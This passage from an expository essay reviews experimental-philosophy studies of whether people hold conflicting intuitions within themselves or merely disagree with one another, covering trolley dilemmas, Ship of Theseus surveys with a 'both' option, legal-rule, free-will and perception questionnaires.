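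Seventy-one percent of participants chose a compromise in at least one of the two rounds. Their choices were also consistent. A person is inconsistent, roughly, if some of their choices imply that one solution is more right than another and other choices imply the reverse. The median participant had no such inconsistencies in the baseline round, while random answers would produce a median of 61. The choices also shifted sensibly with the story. When the researchers fitted their model to the average answers, civilians' lives had a weight of 0.61 out of 1 if neither group had wanted the war, and 0.80 if the soldiers had volunteered.

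Greene replied that the dual-process theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that no version of the theory explains why the compromises are so consistent. Knobe's argument doesn't depend on which side is right, because both allow that several considerations go into a judgement and disagree about how the mind resolves them.

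The trade-off theory, though, offers an alternative explanation for split responses. Guzmán and colleagues say that people may give different weights to the same values because they have had different experiences. On the footbridge, pushing might therefore feel most right to one person and wrong to another. Responses would then split because different people have different intuitions, even though everyone has the same mental processes.

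The theory may not rule out conflict. Guzmán and colleagues compare the system to vision, where we are aware of the final product but not the computation behind it. But they also say that moral intuitions "collide", and they describe a fisherman who feels that it would be wrong to steal from his neighbour and also wrong to neglect his sick brother. Perhaps people feel the separate intuitions first and the combined verdict afterwards. The participants' choices can't settle this, because they would be equally consistent whether or not anyone had felt torn while deciding.

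The theory allows two options to feel equally right, and a person in that state might say they were torn. But they would have one intuition, that the options are tied, rather than two contrary ones. Improving one option slightly might distinguish the two cases. For instance, adding a sixth worker to the track should break an exact tie in favour of pushing, but someone with conflicting intuitions would probably still feel torn.

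Shenhav and Greene (2014), in *Integrative moral judgment*, come closer to measuring the separate inputs. They collected usable answers from 35 people on 48 dilemmas, asking which option would produce better results, which felt worse to do, or which was more morally acceptable. Both of the first two ratings helped to predict the third, as people tended to rate an option more acceptable if it was thought to produce better results and less acceptable if it felt worse. However, each person answered only one question per dilemma, so the researchers predicted a person's moral judgement from other people's ratings. The two reactions influence judgements across a group, but the study doesn't show that any one person had both.

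### Estimating two inclinations in one person

In an ordinary dilemma, refusing to push the man counts both as giving the deontological answer and as failing to give the utilitarian one, so we can't tell whether someone refuses because they care a great deal about the harm or because they care very little about the outcome. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, address this problem with process dissociation, a technique that compares ordinary dilemmas with others in which the harm doesn't have the best consequences. For example, if pushing the man would only stop a trolley from crushing some empty crates, both considerations favour refusing.

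Let C be the rate at which a person rejects harm when rejecting it also has the best consequences, and I the rate when it doesn't. The method assumes that the person answers by the consequences in some proportion of dilemmas, U. In the remaining dilemmas, they reject the harm for its own sake in a proportion D, and accept it otherwise. This gives two equations:

C = U + (1 − U) × D

I = (1 − U) × D

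Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U = C − I, and rearranging the second gives D = I / (1 − U). Suppose someone rejects harm in 80% of the dilemmas where the two considerations agree and in 50% of those where they conflict. Then U = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and D = 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

The two estimates can change independently. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task lowered their utilitarian inclinations without affecting their deontological ones, while encouraging empathy raised only the deontological ones. Patil and colleagues (2021) stress that the dual-process theory doesn't treat the two processes as inversely proportional, so a person can have strong inclinations of both kinds. These results are good evidence for the first premise. The effect of the extra task casts some doubt on the second, however, because it suggests that the utilitarian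 process may fail to finish when people are busy.

The estimates depend on the assumptions behind the equations. For example, refusing harm usually means doing nothing in both kinds of dilemma, so someone who is just reluctant to act would get a higher D without caring more about harm.

Even if we accept the assumptions, two positive estimates don't show that a person felt both inclinations in any one dilemma. Suppose the person in the example faces 100 dilemmas where the considerations conflict. According to the equations, they accept harm in 30 because of the consequences, reject it in 50 because of the harm itself, and accept it in the other 20 for neither reason. They might have felt torn in all 100, or they might have thought only about the consequences in the 30 and only about the harm in the 50, and never felt torn. U and D are the same in both cases, because the equations describe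 which inclination decided each answer, not whether the other was present.

Knobe considers a similar possibility for legal rules. A person might have a 65% chance of having only the textualist intuition about any case, and a 35% chance of having only the purposivist one. Knobe knows of no research that develops this idea in detail and tests it. Process dissociation couldn't rule out the same possibility for moral judgments, since someone who never had both intuitions about the same case could still have positive estimates for both processes.

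## Conflict within a person or disagreement between people: the Ship of Theseus

Asking people is a more direct way to find out whether they have both intuitions about a case, as long as one of the available answers lets them say so. Researchers have done this with the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a thing survives the replacement of its parts. The studies arose from a dispute about an earlier survey, in which everyone had to choose one of two ships and many people chose each.

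### Two ships and two criteria

The Greek biographer Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved the ship in which Theseus had returned, replacing old timbers with sound ones from time to time. Philosophers argued about whether it was still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes later added a second ship, built by someone who kept the old planks as they were removed and put them back together in the same order. The repaired ship seems to be the original, because repairing a ship doesn't normally give us a new one. But the reassembled ship also seems to be the original, because we can take a thing apart and put it back together without making a new thing. Two different ships can't both be the original, and Hobbes called the idea that they could be "absurd".

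Each answer uses a different criterion for whether an object has persisted. The repaired ship has continuity of form with the original, since it kept its structure while the planks changed, whereas the reassembled ship has continuity of matter, since it has the same planks.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is much of a puzzle. David Wiggins called the case "irreclaimably paradoxical", while Brian Smart thought it had an "obvious solution", namely that the repaired ship is the original. Philosophers still debate Hobbes's version, for instance in Lundgren's *Hobbes' Ship of Theseus* (2025). Smart may have meant only that one answer is clearly correct. If he also meant that the case strikes people as having one answer, a survey can test that claim.

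### The rowboat survey

In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020) wanted to know whether readers find the case puzzling, not which ship is the original. They suggest that a thought experiment meant to provoke people into philosophy should leave them "inclined to assert two prima facie inconsistent propositions", that is, two claims that at first sight can't both be true. They call this Ambivalence. A second condition, Universality, requires the same effect on readers from all cultural backgrounds.

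In the story, John built a rowboat named Drifter thirty years ago and has since replaced every plank. He kept the old planks, and last month he assembled them exactly according to his old plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to Suzy and Andy, but they disagree about which boat is Drifter. Suzy thinks it is the repaired boat, because John was only doing normal maintenance. Andy thinks it is the reassembled boat, because it has the original planks in their original arrangement. Participants had to agree with either Suzy or Andy, and then rated how certain they were from 0 to 100%.

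Rose and colleagues surveyed 2,722 people in 22 locations. After they removed 296 who got a question about the planks wrong, 64% of the rest agreed with Suzy, including 82% in Italy and 50% in Mongolia. In a sample of the Nasa, an indigenous people in Colombia, 71% agreed with Andy. People were about 79% certain on average, whichever boat they chose.

Rose and colleagues concluded that people across cultures are ambivalent about the case. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

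1. In the places surveyed, a substantial share of people chose each boat.
2. Those who chose the less popular boat understood the story and were confident, so they were probably not guessing.
3. Therefore, continuity of form and continuity of matter are both part of people's concept of persistence.
4. The two criteria favour different boats in this story, so readers feel drawn to both before they settle on one.

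The first two steps are reasonable, but the third could mean either that everyone has one concept containing both criteria, or that some people have a concept based on form and others have one based on matter. If 64% of people judged only by form and 36% only by matter, the first two steps would still be true, but no individual would have conflicting intuitions. Rose and colleagues explain the variation by saying that people weight the criteria differently. That doesn't rule out the second reading, because some people may give one criterion no weight at all.

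The survey also included the Cognitive Reflection Test. Of the people who got none of its three problems right, 76% chose the repaired boat, compared with 58% of those who got all three right. Perhaps people who reflect more are more likely to see the attraction of Andy's answer. But this too compares different people, so it can't show that any one of them was drawn to both answers.

### The objection

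Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus*, object that the Ambivalence condition is ambiguous. To say that readers feel inclined to assert two inconsistent claims could mean that some readers are inclined to assert one and other readers the other, or that each reader is inclined to assert both. The survey shows disagreement between readers, but only conflict within a reader is a good sign of a puzzle. For example, someone who sees that the sentence "this sentence is false" is false if it is true, and true if it is false, doesn't know what to say about it, even if they have never met anyone who disagrees with them.

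They compare the rowboat survey with a disagreement about the novelist who writes as Elena Ferrante. Some people think Ferrante is the historian Marcella Marmo, and others think Ferrante is the writer Domenico Starnone. There is evidence for each view, but someone who suspects Marmo need not feel inclined to suspect Starnone. Nobody thinks this disagreement threatens the principle that one thing can't be identical to two different things. The ship story seems to threaten it only for a reader who is inclined to identify the original ship with both ships.

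Their other comparison is with surveys about the name "Gödel". In a 2009 study by Machery and two colleagues, participants in Mongolia split 66% to 34% over whom the name referred to, very close to the 64% to 36% split over the rowboats. Those researchers concluded that many people don't share the philosopher Saul Kripke's intuition about the case, not that the case was a puzzle. It is hard to see why nearly the same percentages should show disagreement about Gödel but inner conflict about Drifter.

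Campdelacreu and colleagues also complain that participants who did feel torn had no way to say so. They recommend adding the answers "both", "neither" and "I do not know". They would also have participants first consider a wall that stays the same wall while someone gradually replaces its bricks, then a watch that stays the same watch after someone takes it apart to clean it, and finally the ships. By then, participants would be well placed to notice that the two principles clash.

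Adding more answers seems clearly right. The three steps are riskier if the aim is to learn what intuitions people have when they encounter the case, because the wall and the watch might create a conflict that the ships alone would not. The rowboat story has a milder version of this problem, since Suzy and Andy each give their reasons.

The high certainty ratings don't show whether the conflict is within each person or between people. Campdelacreu and colleagues note that the ratings might even suggest that there is no puzzle, but they don't pursue this because they think the story was a poor test either way. People may apply both principles in ordinary cases and let one override the other when the two conflict. If people disagreed about which principle takes priority, they would confidently give opposite answers without feeling any conflict themselves. But a person can also be confident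 of an answer and still have a contrary intuition, much as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal.

The objection succeeds against the four-step argument above. But the further conclusion that the survey has "no bearing" on whether the case is a puzzle is a little too strong. If 98% of people had chosen the repaired boat, Smart's view would look more plausible and widespread conflict would look less likely. The actual split removed that reason to doubt that people are torn, but we would also expect a split if people simply disagree.

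### Counting the answers person by person

Vilius Dranseika, one of the many contributors to the rowboat survey, later tried to meet the objection in *Two Ships of Theseus*. The paper starts with data from a 2019 study by Kristan Marchak and Geoffrey Hall. Their participants answered a separate question about each ship, rating whether it was the original (labelled X) from 1 ("very sure no") to 6 ("very sure yes"). The average was 4.54 for the ship with old planks and 3.81 for the one with new planks.

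Those averages don't show how many people accepted both ships as the original. Dranseika counted any answer from 4 to 6 as agreement and sorted the 52 participants into groups. Twenty-two of them (42%) agreed that each ship was the original, 39% accepted only the ship with old planks, and 17% accepted only the ship with new planks. One person rejected both.

If everyone had answered at random, about 25% would have accepted both ships and about 13 people would have rejected both. Instead, 42% accepted both (p = 0.006 compared with chance) and only one person rejected both, so the participants were clearly not all guessing. But people who tend to agree with whatever a survey asks would also have accepted both ships, so a rate above 25% is only weak evidence of conflict.

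A later experiment with real objects had the opposite result. Marchak and Hall (2022), in *Children's Understanding of Proper Names and Descriptions*, showed adults and children toys such as a truck with three separable parts. One group heard that the truck was Tommy. The experimenter replaced its parts one at a time with identical ones, then put the old parts back together as a second truck. When the experimenter asked "Is this Tommy?" about each truck separately, adults usually said yes only to the truck made of the old parts.

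The toys may have been a weak test of whether continuity of form affects people's judgments, because the experimenter replaced all three parts in one sitting and the new truck didn't have thirty years of use and maintenance behind it. Some participants may also have felt torn and then decided that only one truck could have the name. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people feel torn about every object whose parts are replaced.

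The experiment also shows that the question's wording matters. Adults who had heard "this is my truck" instead of a name usually said yes to both trucks, since the experimenter owned all the parts. "Theseus's ship" could likewise just mean a ship that belongs to Theseus, and a person could say that of both ships without conflict.

### Five studies with a "both" option

Dranseika's own five studies use a proper name for the boat or ship. They had 542 participants in total, all native English speakers from the US or the UK. Participants could choose the repaired boat, the reassembled boat, both or neither. On the next page they had to say which of the two boats was the better candidate, and could not choose both. They rated their certainty after each answer.

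| Study | Story | Wording of "both" | Participants | Chose repaired boat when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rowboat, for an outing | "there is a sense" | 100 | 66% |
| 2 | Rowboat, for a museum | "there is a sense" | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | Rowboat, for an outing | "inclined to say" | 135 | 67% |
| 4 | Short story of a ship | "inclined to say" | 110 | 32% |
| 5 | Short story of a ship | "makes sense to say" | 97 | 43% |

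"Both" was the most common answer in every study, chosen by 44% to 71% of participants. Only 3% to 7% chose "neither". In total, 292 of the 542 participants (54%) chose "both". The result was weakest in Study 3, where 44% chose "both" and 34% chose only the repaired boat, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

About four in ten participants still chose a single boat when they could have chosen both. Some of them probably had only one intuition, so the split in forced-choice answers may come partly from conflict within people and partly from disagreement between them.

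### What people meant by "both"

These numbers may not reflect how many people had conflicting intuitions. In Studies 1 and 2, people who chose "both" agreed that Suzy was right in a sense and that Andy was too. Someone who felt no conflict could still agree because they thought the question had two meanings, or because they thought Suzy and Andy each had a point.

The question in Study 5 was what "makes sense to say", and a person can grant that a claim makes sense without being drawn to it. To choose a single ship, participants also had to agree that it "only makes sense" to call that ship Theseus, so a participant with one intuition who found the other view understandable would have had to choose "both".

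In Studies 3 and 4, people who chose "both" agreed that they felt inclined to say that one boat was the original and "at the same time" felt inclined to say this of the other. This wording comes closest to describing conflicting intuitions, because it is about the participant's own reaction and anyone who chose a single boat had to deny feeling inclined towards the other. However, people can feel inclined to say something after reasoning about it, and "at the same time" can just mean "on the other hand". Knobe presents the results of Study 5 as evidence for conflicting intuitions, but Studies 3 and 4 are better evidence.

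Some participants also explained their answers. A 21-year-old man who chose "both" wrote, "I completely get both sides." He thought the reassembled boat was physically Drifter, while the other had "lived the life of John's boat", and he had run into the same problem with his bicycles. He may have had two intuitions or just understood two arguments. Another participant, whose answer sounds less like an argument, wrote, "I'm not sure really. I just feel they both are." Others wrote that the question was "very tricky" or that "this one fizzled my brain".

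People who chose one boat often sounded untroubled. "Obviously, it is the boat that has always been Drifter," wrote a woman of 34. A man of 24 compared the reassembled boat to an engine that someone takes apart to clean. Participants drew opposite conclusions from the slow pace of the repairs. Most who mentioned it thought gradual change preserved the boat's identity, as with a person who gets a new hip or knee. But a man of 66 compared the repaired boat to a pop group that has lost all its original members and "is simply a covers band".

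None of the explanations suggested that Drifter was in two places at once, so people don't seem to have chosen "both" because they thought one boat had become two. Answers may differ when a person splits in two. In *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, De Freitas and Rips (2024) told participants about Derek, who steps into a teleporter and comes out as two people in two houses. Sixty-two percent said that both people were Derek. Another group answered a practical question about who could get into bed with Derek's wife, and 57% said both could.

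De Freitas and Rips take the lower figure as a sign that some "both" answers don't reflect a deep commitment, though a drop of five percentage points suggests this is true of only a few people. It might be useful to ask a similar question about the boats, such as which one John would owe the buyer if he had sold Drifter before the dispute began. Someone who could name one boat, but still felt inclined to say that each was Drifter, would be a much clearer case of conflicting intuitions than someone who only ticked "both".

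### Caution, politeness and confidence

Some people may choose "both" because they would rather not take sides. *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys* (Suzer Gurtekin, 2022) reports that between 11% and 49% of people in telephone surveys choose a middle answer to a two-sided question when they are offered one, but would not volunteer it. The effects of offering a middle answer are related to wanting to make a good impression and to putting in little effort. "Both" is not exactly a middle answer, but a polite or hurried participant might use it as one.

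Politeness towards Suzy and Andy can't fully explain the "both" answers, because the short story in Studies 4 and 5 has no characters who disagree and "both" was still the most common answer. The certainty ratings also count against this explanation. People who chose "both" to be polite while privately favouring one boat should have been fairly sure of their answer once they had to pick. In Study 1, people who first answered "both" had a median certainty of 65% when they had to pick, compared with 90% for people who had already chosen a single boat. Dranseika also found this kind of difference in Studies 2, 3 and 5, but not in Study 4.

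When "both" was available, the people who chose it were about as certain of their answer as everyone else, so they were not just less confident in general. They seem to have been unsure specifically about which boat to pick, as we would expect if they were drawn to each.

Someone with no intuition either way would also be unsure when forced to pick. The studies did not include the "I do not know" answer that Campdelacreu and colleagues had recommended. One woman who chose "both" wrote that she could see both points of view and so would "remain undecided". But in Studies 3 and 4, participants could choose "neither" if they felt drawn to neither boat, and very few did.

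In the forced choice of Study 1, median certainty was 75% for the whole sample but only 65% among those who had chosen "both". The rowboat survey by Rose and colleagues could therefore have included many people who felt torn, even though its average certainty was 79%.

### Which boat people chose when they had to

When forced to choose, people did not consistently favor either criterion. Most chose the repaired boat in Studies 1 and 3, but 68% chose the reassembled ship in Study 4. The change was just as large among those who had chosen "both". Of these, 27% picked the reassembled boat in Studies 1 and 3, compared with 71% in Study 4. Studies 3 and 4 both asked what people felt inclined to say, so the difference probably came from the story. Perhaps people were more willing to choose the repaired boat when the story had Suzy point out that John had only done normal maintenance.

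The museum story tested Wiggins's suggestion that someone looking for an archaeological relic and someone looking for a working ship might pick out different objects. When John had promised to lend Drifter for an exhibition, 50% of participants chose the repaired boat, compared with 66% when he had promised to lend it for an outing. This fits the suggestion, although even in the exhibition story participants chose the reassembled boat only as often as the repaired one.

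These results are evidence against the view that one criterion always overrides the other. They also fit Knobe's idea that what gives people two intuitions may be separate from what leads them to choose an answer, since "both" was the most common answer whichever boat more people picked in the forced choice. But the details of a story might also make one of the intuitions stronger, and then the causes of the intuitions would be less separate from the causes of the choice.

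The five studies can't show whether people outside the US and the UK are torn, as Universality requires. In Italy, where 82% chose the repaired boat, many people may have been drawn to both boats and resolved the conflict in the same way, or most may never have felt that the reassembled boat was Drifter. Offering the same four answer options to people in Italy and to the Nasa, who mostly chose the reassembled boat, would help decide between these explanations.

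## Conflict or mere inconsistency: agreeing with both sides

The "both" option in the ship studies let people report a conflict in a single answer. Other researchers ask separate questions and look for people whose answers clash. A clash of this kind is an inconsistency, and someone can be inconsistent without being drawn both ways. Suppose a person agrees on page one of a questionnaire that the midnight singer violated the rule, and agrees on page six that she did not. They may have both intuitions, but other things could lead to the same two answers:

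- They weren't paying attention and skimmed one of the statements.
- They tend to agree with whatever a survey puts in front of them. Researchers call this habit acquiescence bias.
- They misread a statement, for example by missing the word "not".
- They had one intuition on page one and the contrary one on page six, because they thought first about the rule's wording and later about its purpose.

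Studies of rules, free will and vision have all found people who agree with both sides of a question, but some of these studies address alternative explanations much better than others.

### Rules: the text in one case, the purpose in another

Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues report six experiments in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*. Participants read about a written rule and judged whether someone had violated it. In one story, a city bans dogs from restaurants because diners have complained about unruly pets. A blind person who brings in a well-behaved guide dog violates the text of the rule but not its purpose, while a performer who brings in a misbehaving monkey violates only its purpose.

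Knobe reanalysed data in which each participant had judged four cases, two like the guide dog and two like the monkey. A pure textualist would find a violation in both guide-dog cases and neither monkey case, and a pure purposivist would do the reverse. The overwhelming majority of participants fitted neither pattern. They followed the text in some cases and the purpose in others, but followed the text more often.

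This is good evidence that people don't divide into textualists and purposivists who apply one standard to everything. Knobe also takes it as some evidence that each participant has both intuitions. But a person can have textualist intuitions about some cases and purposivist intuitions about others without having both about the same case.

The alternative that Knobe considers for legal rules shows how little the mixture proves. If each case independently has a 65% chance of producing only the textualist intuition, and otherwise produces only the purposivist one, the chances of a uniform set of answers are:

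Four textualist answers: 0.65^4 ≈ 0.179

Four purposivist answers: 0.35^4 ≈ 0.015

In total, about 19% of people would give the same answer every time, so 81% would give a mixture even though nobody felt conflicted about any case. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin four times, 87.5% would have given a mixture.

A finer count of the answers wouldn't help distinguish conflict from mere inconsistency. On these assumptions, about 38% of people would give three textualist answers and one purposivist answer, and about 31% would give two of each. People who feel torn about every case and side with the text 65% of the time would produce the same percentages.

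Some mixed answers can come from a single, steady standard. Someone who thinks you violate a rule by going against either its text or its purpose would find a violation in all four cases, which counts as two textualist answers and two purposivist ones. Someone who thinks a violation has to go against both would find none, and would also count as mixed. Anyone who said "yes" every time out of habit would count as mixed too.

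Ratings also depended on details of the stories that had nothing to do with the rule. In another of the experiments, with 168 students, Flanagan and colleagues varied how badly the character behaved in other respects. In one version, for instance, the dog owner was carrying the animal in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. In cases that violated only the rule's text, the average rating for "violated the rule" was 4.37 out of 7 when the character was blameworthy and 2.60 otherwise. A participant could therefore have had one clear intuition about each case and still have given mixed answers, because the cases differed in such details.

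Flanagan and colleagues excluded participants who failed an attention check, 41 of 254 in one experiment and 91 of 450 in another. This was important because people who weren't reading would mostly have given mixed answers. The first of these experiments also included a check for habitual agreement. Participants were asked whether the character had violated the statute, whether they were breaking the rules, and whether they were complying with the legislation. Someone who agreed with everything would have said yes to all three. But once the researchers had reversed the scoring of the last question, the answers were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.90, where 1 is the maximum), so habitual agreement can't have had much influence there.

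People who had to answer within four seconds went against the text more often than people who had to wait before answering. Perhaps reflection moves some people from the purpose towards the text, but we can't tell from this comparison whether they still have the intuition they started with.

### Free will: rating opposed statements separately

Asking the same person about both sides of one issue would be more informative. Deery, Davis and Carey (2014), in *The Free-Will Intuitions Scale and the question of natural compatibilism*, did this because they thought forced choices could be badly misleading. They imagine 100 people choosing between A and B. Fifty clearly prefer A, and the other fifty are so torn that they choose at random and split evenly. The result is 75 to 25 in favour of A, which looks like a strong preference even though half the sample had none.

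In their questionnaire, people rated a long series of statements one at a time, from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement. Some statements were about what philosophers call sourcehood, the idea that a person acts freely if they are the source of their action in the right way. According to a compatibilist statement, Hannah is the ultimate source of her actions if she decides on the basis of her own reasons. According to an incompatibilist one, to be the ultimate source of his actions, Owen must also have had the final say about how he responds to such reasons.

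Other statements were about the ability to do otherwise. In a compatibilist example, Audrey might have taken a different job, but only if she had wanted it more. In an incompatibilist one, the speaker could have bought a different dish soap even with exactly the same preferences and desires. The final round of the research, with about 250 participants, gave these results:

| Kind of freedom | Average for compatibilist statements | Average for incompatibilist statements | Correlation between the two |
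|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcehood | 5.12 | 4.86 | 0.46 |
| Ability to do otherwise | 5.06 | 4.27 | −0.16 |

Participants agreed with both sides on average, but an average can hide two opposed camps. If the sample had consisted of convinced compatibilists and convinced incompatibilists, agreement with one side would have had a strong negative correlation with agreement with the other. For sourcehood, the correlation was clearly positive, and Knobe's plot of individual participants showed that most agreed with both positions.

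A habit of agreeing could produce this pattern, but participants were evidently not agreeing with whatever they read. If some people agree more readily than others with everything, the ratings of any two statements will tend to rise and fall together. Yet ratings of the two sides of the ability to do otherwise had a slightly negative correlation. On average, participants also disagreed with statements of fatalism, the view that some things will happen no matter what anyone thinks or wants (2.95), and with statements that trace people's decisions to distant causes such as the Big Bang (3.08). A mild habit of agreeing may still have raised all these figures a little.

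Misreading is harder to rule out. The statement about Owen is supposed to set a condition that nobody could meet if determinism were true. A reader might instead take it as a reminder that people do have the final say. That reader could agree with the statements about both Hannah and Owen simply because they think people are in charge of what they do. This explanation fits the finding that agreement with the incompatibilist sourcehood statements correlated positively (0.31) with agreement that people are morally responsible.

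Deery and colleagues have some evidence that participants distinguished the two sides. They used factor analysis, which identifies groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and the compatibilist and incompatibilist statements formed separate groups. The separation was less clear for sourcehood than for the ability to do otherwise, so the statements that gave the best evidence of conflict were also the ones participants were most likely to have confused.

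Feltz and Millan make the related proposal that most people will attribute free will to others "no matter what", and so only appear to be compatibilists. If they were right, agreement with the compatibilist statements would be weak evidence that people have a specifically compatibilist intuition. Andow and Cova reject this proposal in *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken*.

Some people may also have agreed with both sides without contradicting themselves. Someone can consistently think that Audrey would have needed a stronger desire to take the other job, but that a shopper could have picked up the other soap for no reason. Judging Hannah and Owen differently need not be a contradiction either, since they are different people, although it is hard to see why a higher standard should apply to Owen.

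The ratings could also miss some conflicts. Knobe finds that the opposed sourcehood statements both seem true, but noticed that they contradict each other and so would presumably not have agreed with both as a participant. A participant who rejected one statement for this reason would appear to have only one intuition.

### Vision: do we see objects or mental images?

Allen and colleagues checked much more thoroughly what people's agreement meant. They studied a dispute about what happens when we look at something. Direct realists think that we see the object itself, without being aware of anything that stands in for it. Indirect realists think that we see objects by being aware of mental images that the objects cause in us. Philosophers usually assume that direct realism is common sense and that people come to indirect realism only through science or philosophical argument.

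The questionnaire put each view into statements about ordinary things, such as these:

| Topic | Direct realist statement | Indirect realist statement |
|---|---|---|
| What you see | You see just the orange, without any mental image of it | You see a mental image of the tomato, and not only the tomato itself |
| How you recognise it | You just see that there is an apple, without consciously working it out | You consciously work out that something is a lemon, and don't just see that it is |
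| What you know from seeing it | You know that it is a potato, and not just that it looks like one | You know only that it looks like a banana, and not that it is one |

The first pair also had a version in which the object causes the image, making four pairs of statement types. Most of the statements affirm one view and explicitly deny the other, so a participant would have to misread them quite badly to miss the disagreement, whereas the one about Hannah and Owen would be easy to miss.

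In a survey of 100 people that the same researchers published in 2023, at least 40% endorsed each view and over 20% endorsed both. The sample was small, and most people have never wondered whether they see bananas or images of bananas, so the participants could have been making up their answers on the spot. The 2026 paper therefore reports three studies that were larger or more thorough. In the first, 500 people in the UK rated 48 statements on a seven-point scale. In the second, 319 people rated the best 32 of these. In the third, 59 people filled in the shorter questionnaire twice, four weeks apart.

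### How many people were torn

The researchers counted the people who accepted both views, whom they call "torn souls", in three ways. The first counted everyone whose average rating was above the midpoint of 4 for both views. The second also required the two averages to be less than a point apart. For the third, a computer program sorted participants into four groups by how similar their ratings were, and the researchers counted the group with high ratings for both views.

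| Method | Sample of 500 | Sample of 319 |
|---|---|---|
| Both averages above the midpoint | 13% | 23% |
| Both above the midpoint and less than a point apart | 16% | 26% |
| Automatic grouping | 14% | 16% |

The figures in the second row are higher than those in the first in both samples (81 people against 67, and 82 against 74). This is puzzling, because anyone who meets the second row's criterion should also meet the first's. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the range of 13% to 26% is best taken as approximate.

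These percentages are also unimpressive by themselves. Someone who filled in the whole questionnaire at random would have a little under a one in four chance of averaging above the midpoint for both views. The threshold is also low, since a person who averaged 4.1 for each view would count as torn by the first method. And because each average covers all the topics, a person could count as torn without agreeing with both sides on any one topic. For example, they might fully accept the direct view of what we see and the indirect view of what we know, and be neutral about most of the rest.

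Most people took sides. By the first method, 56% of the sample of 500 accepted direct realism and 48% accepted indirect realism. If the two attitudes had been unrelated, about 27% would have accepted both, but only 13% did. In the sample of 319, 23% accepted both, close to the 25% expected if the attitudes were unrelated. Going by people's ratings, then, the split over vision is mainly a disagreement between people, though a substantial minority accept both views. This doesn't refute Knobe, because people who took sides may also have had the contrary intuition, but it doesn't support the claim that most people have both intuitions.

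### Were they guessing, or just agreeing?

Guessing can't explain the pattern of answers. When 93 people from the second and third studies answered the same questions again about a month later, their first and second ratings correlated at between 0.60 and 0.75 for each of the eight types of statement. Random answers would have given correlations near zero. The researchers had left out three people whose ratings changed unusually much, which probably raised the correlations a little, but three out of nearly a hundred can't account for correlations this high. People also rated statements of the same type similarly when the objects differed, as we would expect if they had read the statements.

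A habit of agreeing is a more serious possibility, because it could easily last a month and would then produce stable ratings too. To guard against it, the researchers showed half of the participants the answer options in reverse order. This made no significant difference, which they regard as evidence against acquiescence bias. But the result mainly rules out a habit of ticking the top option, since someone who likes to agree will look for the word "agree" wherever it is.

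The relation between the two views is better evidence. In the statistical model that best fitted the ratings, acceptance of the direct view of what we see correlated at −0.69 with acceptance of the indirect view. A strong habit of agreeing would have pushed this figure towards zero or above it. It should also have produced many more people who accepted both views than people who accepted neither, but in the sample of 319, the first method found 74 who accepted both and 70 who accepted neither. The near tie suggests that the habit of agreeing was not strong, but it may also mean that many people in both groups had no firm view and happened to fall just above or below the midpoint.

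Allen and colleagues also used factor analysis. If everyone had judged the statements by how far they accepted direct realism, people who agreed more with the direct realist statements would have agreed less with the indirect realist ones, and all the statements would have belonged to one factor. Instead, the direct realist statements belonged mainly to one factor and the indirect realist statements to another. The researchers had predicted this from the theory that people store the two views in separate belief fragments.

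The finding is suggestive, but a model with just those two factors fitted the data poorly. A three-factor model did fit, but only after the researchers left out two of the four types of indirect realist statement. Their analysis also suggests that the indirect view isn't a single, unified view. Only about 59% of participants consistently accepted or consistently rejected its claims about images, recognition and knowledge, compared with 75% for the direct view.

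### Did they notice the contradiction?

After the ratings, the researchers showed participants pairs of opposed statements and asked them to judge whether both could be true together, ignoring whether either actually was. For comparison, other pairs used "see" in two different senses, as in going to see what some teachings are about and seeing the people who matter to you. Well over half of the people who had accepted both views said the opposed statements were incompatible.

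These people did not treat "seeing an orange" and "seeing an image of an orange" as two compatible descriptions of the same thing. The researchers conclude that most of them were aware of the conflict when they agreed with both views. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the question came after the ratings and put the two statements side by side. Some participants may have noticed the contradiction only then, and might have changed their ratings if they could. The researchers suggest that the question led some people to revise their answers a month later.

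Participants also watched short animations. In the one meant to show indirect realism, an arrow moves from an apple to a person's eye, a screen showing an apple appears inside the head, and then cogs start turning. Some participants who had accepted only the direct realist statements understood this animation as intended and agreed that it accurately showed what happens when we see an apple. Including them raises the share of participants who endorsed both views in some form to about 20–30%. But a picture and a sentence may prompt different thoughts, and someone who accepts one and then the other ten minutes later may not have felt any conflict.

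### Do the ratings reflect how people think?

If people's ratings express real views, they should be related to how those people think about other questions. The third study tested this with two further tasks, and only one gave the predicted result.

In the successful one, a scientist removes Alex's brain, keeps it alive in a vat, and has a computer send it exactly the signals it would normally receive. Participants said how confident they were that they could rule out that something like this had happened to them. Indirect realists should be less confident, because if we are only ever aware of mental images, a computer could produce the same images. All eight correlations went in the predicted direction, and seven were statistically significant. The strongest was −0.44, for statements such as the one about knowing only that something looks like a banana.

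A habit of agreeing can't easily explain these results, since agreement with the two views correlated with opposite answers about the vat. The ratings therefore have something to do with how people reason. But the correlations are for the whole sample of 59 people, most of whom had probably taken a side, so they don't show whether the torn participants used both views or only one when they thought about Alex.

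In the other task, John lies in bed and vividly hallucinates a tiger. Allen and colleagues expected indirect realists to be more willing to say that John sees a tiger, because they think ordinary seeing involves mental images too. But 71% of those who accepted only direct realism said that he sees a tiger, as did 69% of those who accepted only indirect realism. Allen and colleagues suggest that everyone has the same concept of seeing and that people use their views about vision only for other kinds of thinking. That may be right, but they proposed it after their prediction had failed, so it needs a separate test.

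### Where the two views might come from

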